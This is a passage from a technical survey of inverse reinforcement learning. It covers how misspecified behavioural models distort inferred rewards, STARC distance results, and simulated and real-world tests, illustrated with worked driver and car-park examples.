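The driver therefore follows the sat-nav about 2.7 times (a factor of e) as often as the geometric-mean rule allows. If the analyst estimates the probabilities from n recorded trips, the natural logarithm of this ratio, which is 1 here, has a standard error of about 2.15/√n. The mismatch would be clear after 100 trips, where the standard error is 0.22, and borderline after 20, where it is 0.48. If the driver never takes one of the actions, the logarithm of its frequency is undefined, and the analyst has to add a small count to every action first.

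Cao and colleagues suggest that, when the equations have no exact solution, an analyst could also use the least-squares values to build a reward that depends on the action as little as possible. That doesn't recover the preference here, because the least-squares value of d has the wrong sign with each of the three references for the log-odds: 1.4 with action 2, 0.6 with action 1, and 1 with the sat-nav.

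Whether drivers use the sat-nav more or less than the rule requires helps to identify the cause of the mismatch. If each driver in a pool is a noisy planner with a state-only reward, the pool can't use the sat-nav more than the rule requires, because the average of several geometric means is never larger than the geometric mean of the averages. The same is true of one driver whose preferences or temperature change from day to day for reasons the analyst can't see, as long as the roads lead to the same places with the same probabilities. Using the sat-nav too often therefore points to a cause other than these mixtures, such as a preference about the actions themselves. Using it too rarely could result from a mixture, random slips or a dislike of the sat-nav.

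In larger problems, it may be easier to hold back some of the recordings and test how well the fitted model predicts the actions in them. Behavioural cloning can serve as a baseline because it isn't limited to policies that a reward can produce. For the driver with the difficult turn, the state-only fit has a log loss of 1.065 per trip, hardly better than the 1.099 from giving all three actions equal probability. Cloning approaches 0.953 as the number of trips grows.

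A fair comparison between a state-only model and cloning needs enough data. In Abbeel and Ng's grid tests, one baseline copied the demonstrator's action in any state it had seen and acted at random elsewhere. Other baselines used a single rule for each region of the grid. These did better with little data, but they never matched the demonstrator's performance because their rules were too simple to express its behaviour. A state-only model can likewise beat cloning on a few trips and lose to it on many, so it is worth repeating the comparison with increasing amounts of data.

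econirl's *Identification Boundary*, a documentation page for an IRL software package, gives a rule of thumb for adversarial IRL. That method trains a reward together with a classifier that tries to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. In the package's own test, the true reward depended on the action and the fitted reward only on the state. The learned policy drifted towards choosing all actions equally, and its total variation distance from the correct policy, half the sum of the differences in action probabilities, was 0.40. The developers suspect the wrong kind of reward if this distance is still above 0.10 after 200 rounds and the classifier's loss has levelled off above log 2, the loss from guessing. They advise changing the method in that case, since longer training won't help. The exact thresholds are specific to one package, and the corresponding distance for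 the driver with the difficult turn is 0.22.

These checks can rule out a model, but a model that passes them may still have the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong could easily score lower. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, the first model would wrongly predict that the person would carry on with the task. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, in this case those for the last day.

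Adding action features can also produce a perfect fit with the wrong preference. The driver who values Y by 1 more than X and has a penalty of 2 on the turn chooses the three actions on 33%, 12% and 55% of trips. A driver who values X by 1 more than Y, doesn't mind the turn and gets a bonus of 1 from following the sat-nav chooses them at the same rates. Neither a residual test nor held-out trips from the same junction can tell these drivers apart. The new traffic light would distinguish them, because the first driver would start going to Y more often and the second would keep making the same choices.

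Some preferences would stay hidden even then. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. A model in which Bob values smoking would predict his behaviour accurately in many circumstances but still be wrong about what he wants.

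## How large the error in the inferred reward can be

The driver who dreaded one difficult turn seemed to prefer the wrong car park. In a series of papers, Skalse and Abate have studied how wrong a behavioural model must be before such errors appear, and most of their answers are discouraging. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reached a more hopeful answer by adding conditions and measuring the error differently.

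### Which mistakes do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the analyst's assumed model as a function f from rewards to policies, and the demonstrator's real one as g. With unlimited data, the analyst sees the policy g(R⋆), where R⋆ is the true reward, and looks for a reward R_H such that

f(R_H) = g(R⋆)

The model f is robust to g if every such R_H is close enough to R⋆, f recovers a good enough reward when f is correct, and f can produce every policy that g can.

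One standard for "close enough" is that R_H and R⋆ have the same optimal policies. A stricter one is that they rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a machine can't reach the best policy and has to choose among worse ones.

A mistake is harmless only if a demonstrator with reward R behaves exactly as f predicts for some reward equivalent to R. To find the harmless mistakes, it is therefore enough to list the changes to a reward that preserve the chosen standard and check how each affects f's predictions. Two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average, and multiplying by a positive number. The first two changes don't affect either noisy model's predictions. In both models, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the temperature,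 so a wrong temperature is the only mistake that preserves the ranking.

| Assumed model | Demonstrators for whom the optimal policies come out right | Demonstrators for whom the whole ranking comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only those who fit the model | None, even if they fit the model |
| Boltzmann-rational | Those whose most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones | Boltzmann-rational at any temperature |
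| Maximum causal entropy (MCE) | No simple description | MCE at any temperature |

The entry for the whole ranking under the optimal model has one trivial exception, an environment with one state and two actions. The temperature can depend on the demonstrator's reward but must be the same in every state, which excludes the driver who grows tired by the end of the ring road.

Of the three models, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates the most deviation from its assumptions. The demonstrator may choose among the worse actions in any proportions, as long as it takes the best action more often than any other. The theorem also requires every action to have a positive probability, though Skalse and Abate expect that sensible algorithms could work without this condition.

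An MCE demonstrator's most frequent action may not be the best one. Suppose the bridge never jams and is better than the ring road by 0.3, with no discounting and a temperature of 1. An MCE driver still takes the ring road on 60% of trips because it has two exits. Assuming Boltzmann rationality instead of MCE is enough to make an analyst conclude that the ring road is better by 0.39.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

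Equivalence does not distinguish a slightly wrong reward from a disastrous one, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far apart two rewards are. Straight-line distance is a poor measure because multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it a long way without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative are also close together, even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

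The measure belongs to a family called STARC (standardised reward comparison). For each of the two rewards being compared, it takes all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping or by moving reward between outcomes, and picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. It then rescales that reward so that its squares sum to 1. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the two rescaled rewards. It is 0 if the original rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

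For example, a driver picks one of three routes every morning and always starts from the same place the next day. The true rewards are 2 for the bridge, 1 for the ring road and 0 for the tunnel. Shaping can only add the same constant to all three rewards, so subtracting their average gives the shortest equivalent reward vector, (1, 0, −1).

- An inferred reward of (9, 7, 5) becomes (2, 0, −2), which points the same way, so the distance is 0.
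- An inferred reward of (2, 0, 1) becomes (1, −1, 0), which is at an angle of 60° to the true one, so the distance is 0.5.
- An inferred reward of (0, 1, 2) becomes (−1, 0, 1), so the distance is 1.

At a distance of 0.5, the bridge is still the best route in this example, but the other two routes have swapped ranks. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards, but by their definition orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart.

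The distance also limits the damage from acting on the wrong reward. Suppose a machine switches from one policy to another because the inferred reward scores the second at least as high. Under the true reward, the switch loses at most

U × (value of the best policy − value of the worst) × distance

where U is a constant for the environment. A matching lower bound, with a smaller constant, guarantees that some switch really does lose an amount proportional to the distance. Any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

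### Small mistakes in the discount factor or the transitions

Skalse and Abate prove that an analyst who has the right kind of model but the wrong discount factor cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 with any of the three standard models, however small the mistake. This holds in any environment where the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state. Discount factors are hard to determine precisely in practice, and Skalse and Abate note that studies of how people discount the future give a fairly wide range of estimates.

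The proof uses large rewards that cancel at one discount factor but not at another. Suppose the driver can go straight home or stop at a café first. Adding 900 points for going to the café and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it doesn't affect the driver's behaviour at γ = 0.9, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. At γ = 0.91, the same changes make the stop 10 points worse, or 10 points better if both signs are reversed. Two drivers with these rewards and a discount factor of 0.9 therefore act identically, but evaluating their rewards at 0.91 leads to opposite conclusions about the café. Larger changes bring the distance between the two rewards arbitrarily close to 1, and no single inferred reward can then be much closer than 0.5 to both.

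Evaluating the rewards at the driver's own discount factor, 0.9, doesn't help. Many rewards fit the behaviour equally well at the analyst's 0.91 but give different results at 0.9, and the algorithm might return any of them.

The same thing happens with transition probabilities if the reward can depend on the landing state. A reward of 100 for a clear run over the bridge and −300 for a jam averages zero when the chance of a jam is 25%, and so does the same reward with the signs swapped. At 26%, the first averages −4 and the second +4. An error of one percentage point can therefore turn two indistinguishable rewards into opposite ones, and the theorem again rules out any guarantee below 0.5.

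These worst-case results don't imply that a typical inferred reward is this far off. In the café example, a mistake of 0.01 in the discount factor shifted the value of the stop by 10 points only because the offset was 1,000. If the offset could be no larger than 10, the shift would be at most 0.1 points. An analyst who knows that the true reward is modest, and searches only among modest rewards, may therefore make a much smaller error than the theorem's worst case.

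The analyst needs both parts of that assumption. In an appendix to the full-length version, Skalse and Abate show that an algorithm's preference for simple rewards doesn't restore the guarantee if the true reward could be anything. Knowing something about the true reward doesn't restore it either if the algorithm can return any reward, because for every true reward there is a misleading one that the algorithm could return instead.

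### Small errors in the observed policy

Even with the right model and parameters, an analyst who estimates a policy from a finite number of recordings gets it slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that a model tolerates such errors if and only if rewards that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. In a continuous model, a small change in the reward changes the policy only slightly. Both noisy models are continuous, and no continuous model tolerates such errors under the STARC distance.

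Suppose two drivers can each take only the direct road to car park X or the direct road to car park Y. At temperature 1, a driver who prefers X by 0.01 goes there on 50.25% of trips, and one who prefers Y by 0.01 goes to X on 49.75%. Their policies are nearly the same, but the distance between their rewards is 1. An analyst would need about 160,000 recorded trips by the first driver for the 0.25-percentage-point difference from an even split to equal two standard errors.

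Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this example is not too worrying by itself, because real demonstrators are unlikely to have rewards so close to zero. But they show that considering only rewards above some minimum length does not solve the problem, because potential shaping can lengthen a reward without affecting any decision. Their proof does not apply to state-only rewards, because it needs a class that contains every reward of some fixed length. In the car park example, however, adding a constant has the same effect as potential shaping. The rewards (10.005, 9.995) and (9.995, 10.005) are both long, but they still rank the car parks in opposite orders.

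A minimum on the strength of the preference would work. If the analyst knows that the driver prefers one car park to the other by at least 1, the driver must go to X on at least 73% of trips or at most 27%, so a small error can't make one preference look like the other.

If the inferred reward reverses a preference of 0.01 for X over Y, a car that parks at Y loses only 0.01 per trip. STARC still scores this as a complete failure because it measures losses relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. That is harsh if the driver barely cares where the car parks, but behaviour reveals only the reward divided by the temperature, so a very erratic driver with a strong preference would produce the same behaviour.

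### What changes when the reward is state-only

The framework lets the analyst restrict the search to a smaller class of rewards, such as state-only rewards, provided that the true reward belongs to that class. The reward of the driver who dreads the difficult turn depends on the action, so it falls outside the state-only class. None of the guarantees then apply, and the theorems can't be used to work out how far off the inferred reward will be.

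For a demonstrator who really does have a state-only reward, the restriction can remove the problem with the discount factor. Suppose an MCE demonstrator has discount factor γ₁ and soft values v(s), and the analyst assumes γ₂. The wrong discount factor only rescales the values that solve the equations for a state-only reward, to (γ₁/γ₂)v(s). Substituting these into the formula for the reward gives

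R_H(s) = R⋆(s) + (γ₁/γ₂ − 1) v(s)

If all the states are linked, this reward is unique up to a constant. With γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.91, the factor in front of v(s) is −0.011. If v is 10 higher in one state than in another, the inferred difference between their rewards is too low by 0.11. The error now shrinks to zero as the mistake in the discount factor does. It can still be substantial when the discount factor is near 1, since the values can then be many times larger than the rewards.

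Even slightly wrong transition probabilities tend to leave the same equations with no exact solution, because the equations usually far outnumber the free values. Skalse and Abate's framework excludes such cases.

Allowing R(s,a) usually restores an exact solution but makes the reward ambiguous again. State-action rewards can't redistribute reward among the possible next states, and Skalse and Abate suggest that this restriction may give some protection against wrong transitions. But the analyst can still add any potential to the reward, averaging its next-state values with the wrong probabilities. Under the right probabilities these additions no longer cancel, and a large enough potential can outweigh the rest of the reward.

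The requirement that the model can produce the data also means that tolerance for a mistake may not carry over to a smaller class of rewards. According to the appendix, a model that tolerates a mistake on the class of all rewards also tolerates it on any smaller class, unless the mistake makes no difference there. The proof assumes that the smaller class can still explain the same demonstrators, which isn't always true. For instance, if the class contains a single reward, a model with the wrong temperature can't reproduce the demonstrator's policy. The 2024 conference paper handles this correctly by requiring a demonstrator with a reward in the class to behave as the model predicts for another reward in the same class.

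A wrong temperature passes that test for state-only rewards, because multiplying a state-only reward by a number gives another state-only reward. The Boltzmann-rational model also tolerates any demonstrator whose best action is the most frequent, but this tolerance does not pass the test. Suppose the sat-nav now leads to X nine times in ten. A driver who prefers X goes straight there on 50% of trips, goes straight to Y on 40%, and follows the sat-nav on 10%. Going straight to X is both the best action and the most frequent, so a Boltzmann-rational model with a state-action reward correctly ranks it first.

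With a state-only reward, the fit depends only on where the trips end, and 59% of them end at X. A driver with no preference would end at X on 63% of trips, because two of the three actions usually lead there. The fit therefore implies that this driver prefers Y, by about 0.21.

### When a better model guarantees a better reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is bounded by the error in the model of the human. The main condition is strong log-concavity, which means the log-likelihood curves downwards by at least some amount c in every direction as the reward weights change, so it has a single peak.

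A bound of this kind takes two steps. Let w⋆ be the true weights and ŵ the fitted ones. Because of the curvature, the average log-likelihood at ŵ is higher than at w⋆ by at least (c/2)‖ŵ − w⋆‖². But the gain can't exceed D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the demonstrator does and what the model predicts from the true weights, because no model can predict the demonstrator better than the demonstrator's own action probabilities do. Therefore

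‖ŵ − w⋆‖² ≤ 2D/c

This argument holds even when the model cannot reproduce the observed policy, so it applies to the driver with the difficult turn if we count the dislike of the turn as an error in the model of the driver. The true preference is 1 in favour of Y and the inferred one is 0.64 in favour of X, an error of 1.64. Here D is about 0.33 and c about 0.15, so the bound allows an error of up to 2.1. The bound holds, but it is too loose to guarantee that the inferred preference favours the right option. That would require D to be below about 0.07.

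Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship between the two errors on control tasks, using simulated biases and human demonstrations, and found support for their theory.

Skalse and Abate object that a single best-fitting reward rarely exists in practice, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity normally holds. Strong log-concavity fails in exactly the cases that the theorems on discount factors and transitions rely on. The two café rewards predict the same behaviour, so the log-likelihood is flat between them and c is zero. This always happens with an unrestricted state-action reward. The analyst can avoid it by fixing the reward of one state if the reward depends only on the state and the environment is well linked.

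The theorem about small errors in the policy conflicts with the bound only because the two measure distance differently. A preference of 0.01 for X and a preference of 0.01 for Y are almost equal by the straight-line distance that Hong and colleagues use, but as far apart as possible by STARC. An analyst who cares about the total loss in reward can use the first measure, but one who needs to know which car park the driver prefers needs the second.

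Even where c is positive, it can be very small. With the original sat-nav, it is about 0.17 for a driver with no preference between the car parks and about 0.002 for one who prefers X by 10 and hardly ever goes anywhere else. A divergence of 0.01 then allows an error of about 0.3 for the first driver and more than 3 for the second. The bound is therefore weakest for demonstrators who almost always take the best action. Hong and colleagues show that small, adversarially chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

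## Experiments with simulated demonstrators

Researchers who simulate the demonstrator choose its true reward, so they can measure how far an inferred reward is from it, which they can't do with a real person. Simulations can also show typical errors, while most theorems about misspecification concern the worst case.

### Copying or inferring in random environments

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, asked whether inferring a reward is worthwhile if the aim is only to imitate. They generated 100 random MDPs with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. Each action could lead to 2 to 5 next states, with random probabilities, and the discount factor was 0.99. For each MDP they drew a hidden reward, computed an optimal policy for it and recorded a run of 50 to 500 steps. They made 100 such recordings at every length.

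Piot and colleagues trained three learners on these recordings. One was a behavioural cloning classifier. The other two, SCIRL (structured classification-based IRL) and relative entropy IRL, inferred a reward, and a planner then computed an optimal policy for it. Each learner's score was the share of the demonstrator's value that it failed to collect, averaged over all starting states.

On paper, the classifier had the better guarantee. Suppose it picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the states that the demonstrator visits, and no reward is larger than R_max in size. Starting from those states, it loses at most

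2εR_max / (1 − γ)²

SCIRL's bound isn't really comparable with the classifier's, because it concerns the inferred reward and not the true one. It has a similar term with a multiplier that can be larger, plus another term for estimation errors, but this doesn't show that inferring a reward only adds mistakes. The classifier's bound is also uninformative at γ = 0.99 unless ε is below 1%. At exactly 1% it equals 200R_max, the largest possible difference in value between two policies.

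In the experiments, the best-performing method depended on the hidden reward. The first kind of reward gave every state-action pair its own value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With this reward, the classifier outperformed both inverse methods as the recordings grew longer. Mistakes do little lasting harm under such a reward. With seven actions, the best immediate reward in a state averages about 1.35 and the others average about −0.2. A wrong choice therefore loses roughly 1.6 points once, and the next state again has an action worth about 1.35.

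The second kind of reward was sparse, with a value between 0 and 1 on at most one state-action pair in 50 and zero on the rest. The inverse methods did better than before and the classifier slightly worse. The third kind depended only on the state, with one normally distributed value per state. The inverse methods had their best results here and beat the classifier, which did worse again. Piot and colleagues argue that this is because an action now matters only through the states it leads to, so one wrong action can put the learner on a bad path.

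The classifier was also handicapped in states missing from the recording, where it had to choose actions arbitrarily because it kept a separate score for every state-action pair.

Piot and colleagues then repeated the experiment after redrawing the transition probabilities 50 times for each MDP, keeping the same possible next states for each action. As a benchmark, they ran the demonstrator's old policy in the new MDP, which is the best that pure copying can aim for. When every state-action pair had its own reward, the old policy stayed close to optimal, and the classifier was still the better choice. Under the sparse reward, the inverse methods outperformed the old policy once the recordings were long enough. Under the state-only reward, they seemed to need even less data. These results support the claim that a reward carries over to new conditions better than a policy does, at least for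 rewards that make the demonstrator look ahead.

### Too little data, or no reward that fits?

In the first result, the inverse methods did badly when the hidden reward depended on the action and well when it didn't. This doesn't prove that state-only rewards fail when the demonstrator cares about actions. That conclusion would require the methods to have used only state features, and Piot and colleagues never list the features they used.

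*Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) defines SCIRL with a state-only reward, while *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) uses features of state-action pairs. Piot and colleagues restate SCIRL with state-action features and say that their tabular set-up avoids any bias from the choice of representation.

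The sparse reward provides further evidence about the features, because it depended on the action as well as the state. A state-only learner could have headed for the right state but could not have directly rewarded the right action there. The inverse methods improved under this reward, so they probably had state-action features.

If SCIRL used state-action features, the trouble under the first reward was too little data. A table of state-action rewards has 250 to 1,000 entries in these MDPs, compared with 50 to 100 for a state-only table. The demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, so even the longest recording contains at most 100 different state-action pairs. If SCIRL used state features alone, however, its 49 to 99 free parameters would have had to satisfy 200 to 900 inequalities, and often no reward would have made the demonstrator uniquely optimal.

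Neither inverse method is one of the classic algorithms, though each is closely related to one. SCIRL uses the fact that the demonstrator's own Q-function is linear in the reward weights:

Q(s,a) = w·μ(s,a)

Here μ(s,a) is the feature expectations of taking action a in state s and following the demonstrator afterwards. SCIRL trains a classifier that scores each action by w·μ(s,a), then returns w as the reward weights. In the large-margin version, each recorded step i adds the constraint

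w·μ(sᵢ,aᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ w·μ(sᵢ,b) + 1 for every other action b

This resembles maximum margin planning, except that the demonstrator's usual behaviour comes after action b, instead of the best available plan. The algorithm therefore never has to solve a planning problem during training.

Recordings of an optimal demonstrator contain no examples of the other actions. For this case, Klein and colleagues suggest a shortcut that treats any other action as a one-step delay, so that μ(sᵢ,b) = γμ(sᵢ,aᵢ). Substituting this into the constraint gives

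(1 − γ) w·μ(sᵢ,aᵢ) ≥ 1 − ζᵢ

This shortcut leaves out where the other actions lead and searches only for small weights that give the demonstrator's own path a high value. Piot and colleagues probably used it, since they gave SCIRL only the demonstrations. Ng and Russell's program and maximum margin planning both compare the demonstrated action with real alternatives, and they might have done better or worse.

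Relative entropy IRL starts from a baseline policy, such as choosing at random. Among all path distributions whose feature totals roughly match the recordings, it picks the one closest to the baseline's:

P(ζ) = Q(ζ) exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w)

Q(ζ) is the probability of path ζ under the baseline. If the baseline chooses uniformly at random, the formula reduces to the 2008 path formula and has the same optimistic bias about chance outcomes. Every MDP in the experiment had random outcomes, so this bias may also have worsened the method's results. But the formula also lets the transition probabilities cancel when the algorithm estimates its gradient from sampled runs, so the algorithm doesn't need a model of the environment.

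Boularias and colleagues tested the method on a racetrack with 5,100 states. From 10 demonstrations and some random driving, it learned a reward close to the true one and drove almost optimally. A learner that copied the actions recorded in the nearest states needed about 100 demonstrations to do as well. The true reward was a weighted sum of the features supplied, so the algorithm could represent it exactly.

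The demonstrators in Piot and colleagues' study were always optimal as well, so the study can't show what happens when a demonstrator makes slips, plans badly or varies its choices. Piot and colleagues also scored only the learners' behaviour and never compared an inferred reward with the hidden one.

### Biased planners

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, directly tested the effect of a wrong behavioural model. In their random MDPs, the true reward depended only on the state and was always among the candidates the learner considered, so the learner's model could be wrong only about how the demonstrator planned.

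They built their demonstrators by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time:

- Boltzmann noise replaces the maximum over actions with a softmax.
- The illusion of control raises each transition probability to a power n and rescales the results to add up to 1. With n = 2, a driver facing a 25% chance of a jam on the bridge plans as if it were 10%.
- Optimism multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value), and a negative ω gives pessimism. With ω = 1, the driver plans for a 0.4% chance of a jam, exactly the distortion that the path formula produced.
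- Prospect bias shrinks large gains and losses, and can give losses extra weight.
- An "extremal" demonstrator cares about the best moment of a trip instead of the total.
- Three kinds of short-sightedness use a low discount factor, a plan of only a few steps, or hyperbolic discounting.

The main test used 20 random MDPs with 10 states and two actions. Three states carried a reward, each with four possible values, which makes 64 candidate reward functions. The learner used Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of these candidates from runs of 3, 15 or 30 steps. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function.

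The learner performed very poorly when it modelled every demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational at temperature 0.1. The choice of demonstrator model mattered far more than which bias the demonstrator had, and the learner could do worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. A learner that assigns equal probability to all 64 rewards has a log loss of log 64, or about 4.2, while one whose probability for the true reward has fallen to 1 in 1,000 has a log loss of 6.9.

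A small gridworld shows how this happens. The demonstrator plans at most four steps ahead, so it heads for a nearby reward without considering a larger one farther away. The Boltzmann learner assumes that the demonstrator considered both, and infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller. Chan and colleagues used only one temperature for this comparison, and it was low. A low temperature makes the learner treat almost every choice as deliberate, so a higher one might have led to a smaller error.

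In many cases, the learner did better with an imperfect model of the demonstrator's bias than with the Boltzmann assumption. This was true when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, and when it modelled a demonstrator who plans only a few steps as one with a low discount factor, or the other way round. *Investigating the extent to which inverse reinforcement learning can learn rewards from noisy demonstrations*, a study from TU Delft, found that IRL tolerated random actions to some extent but was more vulnerable to biased noise.

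### When a known bias helps

In Chan and colleagues' simulations, when the learner knew the demonstrator's bias exactly, every type of bias except prospect bias revealed more about the reward, at some strength, than optimal behaviour did. They had expected a perfectly rational demonstrator to be the easiest to learn from. With runs of 30 steps, strong optimism worked best, followed by an illusion of control with n = 0.1 (which, despite the name, makes the demonstrator underrate its control) and Boltzmann noise at temperature 0.1.

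An optimal policy often stays the same when the reward changes. Suppose a driver prefers car park Y to car park X by either 1 or 3 points, and can drive straight to either. An optimal driver always goes to Y, so recordings of the trips can't show whether the difference is 1 point or 3. A Boltzmann-rational driver at temperature 1 goes to Y on 73% of trips in the first case and 95% in the second. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems of this kind, the optimal policy reveals nothing about the reward, while the Boltzmann-rational policy identifies it completely if the action probabilities are known exactly.

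A simulated driving task gave the same result. The demonstrator had to merge into traffic, and guessing among the four candidate rewards gives a log loss of 1.386. A demonstrator who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all four rewards, and the learner's log loss was 1.383. The loss fell to 0.824 with a horizon of five steps and to 0.690 with three. A loss of 0.690 corresponds to a typical probability of about 50% for the true reward. The learner could infer more from the short-sighted drivers because those with a strong preference for speed left the road to overtake, while the others merged normally.

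Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to demonstrate short-sightedly on purpose. That would help only if they did it consistently and the learner knew what form the short-sightedness took. The simulated demonstrators each had one bias that the learner could model exactly, while real people have a mixture of biases, some of which nobody has described yet. The finding that wrongly assuming Boltzmann noise harms inference is easier to apply in practice, because many analysts already make that assumption by default.

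### State-only learners and the cost of actions

Chan and colleagues gave the learner the right kind of reward but the wrong model of how the demonstrator plans. Few experiments have directly tested the reverse case, in which a state-only learner watches a demonstrator with preferences about actions. Most experiments with state-only learners use a true reward that is also state-only. *f-IRL* (2020), which learns a reward by matching how often the demonstrator visits each state, guarantees recovery up to a constant in that case. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) reports a close match when the true reward is the negative distance to a goal. The tabular test in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also has a state-only true reward. These experiments show that restricting the learner to state-only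 rewards helps when the true reward is state-only.

Simulated robot tasks come closer to a direct test, because their standard rewards usually include a penalty for large motor forces. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) ran adversarial IRL with a state-only and a state-action reward on four such tasks, with 20 demonstrations each, in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Zeng and colleagues compared the same two kinds of reward on five tasks, using their maximum-likelihood method and a single demonstration. The table gives the average total true reward each learned policy collected.

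| Test | Task | State-only learner | State-action learner | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qureshi and colleagues | Half-cheetah | 121 | 1,826 | 2,140 |
| | Ant | 271 | 646 | 935 |
| | Swimmer | 33 | 50 | 76 |
| | Pendulum | −135 | −118 | −100 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Hopper | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| | Half-cheetah | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| | Walker | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| | Ant | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
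| | Humanoid | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

The two tests seem to contradict each other. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the reward has to depend on the action, and report that robots trained on state-only rewards moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. Zeng and colleagues found that the state-action reward did better on three tasks and the state-only reward on two, mostly by small margins.

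Part of the gap may come from the training method. Zeng and colleagues left adversarial IRL out of their results for these tasks because it did poorly even after a lot of tuning. Unstable training, as well as the missing action penalty, may therefore have contributed to the half-cheetah's score of 121. The ranking was also reversed in Qureshi and colleagues' own transfer test, where an ant retrained with two legs disabled scored 176 using the learned state-only reward and 46 using the state-action one.

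There are also reasons to expect little difference on tasks like these. A robot's state normally includes the speeds of its joints, and different forces produce different speeds. A state-only reward can therefore discourage violent movements by penalising the states they lead to, much as it could capture a dislike of left turns if "home" were split into two states. The force penalty may also be so small compared with the reward for moving forward that a policy can score well without limiting force.

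Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, provide some evidence that the search for a policy can be a bigger obstacle than the kind of reward. They ran a maximum-entropy method with state-only rewards on four of the same robots. The plain version reached 70% of the demonstrator's score on all four, but it reached 90% only on the half-cheetah, after 331 rounds of training. With two changes to the policy search and the same kind of reward, all four robots reached 90% within 180 rounds. But both changes feed the demonstrator's recorded moves into the policy search, which may pull the robot towards the demonstrator's actions whatever the reward is.

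A high score is weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct. Zeng and colleagues point out that their state-only version can learn from the visited states without any record of the actions, so it can't detect how much effort the demonstrator used. None of these robot experiments compared the inferred reward with the true one term by term. The econirl developers' small test at least measured the error in the action probabilities.

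Recent theory hasn't filled this gap. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends its guarantees to mistaken demonstrators in an appendix, but it assumes that some reward close to the true one explains their behaviour. This assumption allows for a demonstrator who is slightly wrong about the goal, or whose temperature differs from the assumed one, but excludes demonstrators whose behaviour no allowed reward explains.

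A direct test would keep the environment and the learner fixed, gradually increase the penalty on one action, and compare the inferred reward with the true one at each level. Testing only one mild penalty could easily reveal no error, because the inferred preference for the driver with the difficult turn reversed only once the penalty was large enough.

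## Tests on people, animals and language models

Researchers can't observe a real demonstrator's reward, so they usually test how well a fitted reward predicts choices the algorithm hasn't seen. Poor predictions can mean that no allowed reward explains the behaviour, but they can also come from missing features, pooling data from different individuals, or too little data. A few studies also have outside evidence about the reward, such as the price of an engine or the demonstrator's own opinion of the result.

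### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their 2008 maximum-entropy method on GPS recordings of 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The states were over 300,000 road segments, and the actions were 900,000 transitions between them. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features that described road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn, and the same weights applied to every driver and destination. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, the researchers trained on about 1,850 trips and tested on 7,403. Each model received the start and end of a trip and had to predict the route.

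| Model | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Rawat and Rust say the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of paths, but the 78.8% is a share of distance. By the stricter measure in the last column, the method got just over half of the trips right.

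The maximum-entropy model also gave the drivers' routes a typical probability of about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 2,700 for the Boltzmann-rational model. Part of this gap may arise because, to save time, Ziebart and colleagues trained their model on a limited set of reasonably good routes. A model that spreads its probability over fewer routes can give each one more.

This relative success was meaningful because the same 22 weights had to work for thousands of trips to different places, which a record of the drivers' habits on one route could not do. For a single destination, some state-action reward can reproduce any policy that gives every action a positive probability, so a good fit would have been less informative.

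Missing features are a more likely cause of the remaining errors than too little data, because 1,850 trips are plenty for estimating 22 weights. Ziebart and colleagues mention time of day and weather, since a driver may avoid one road only at rush hour and a steep one only in winter. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, lets the drivers' utilities depend on context. Pooling 25 drivers may also have hidden differences between them.

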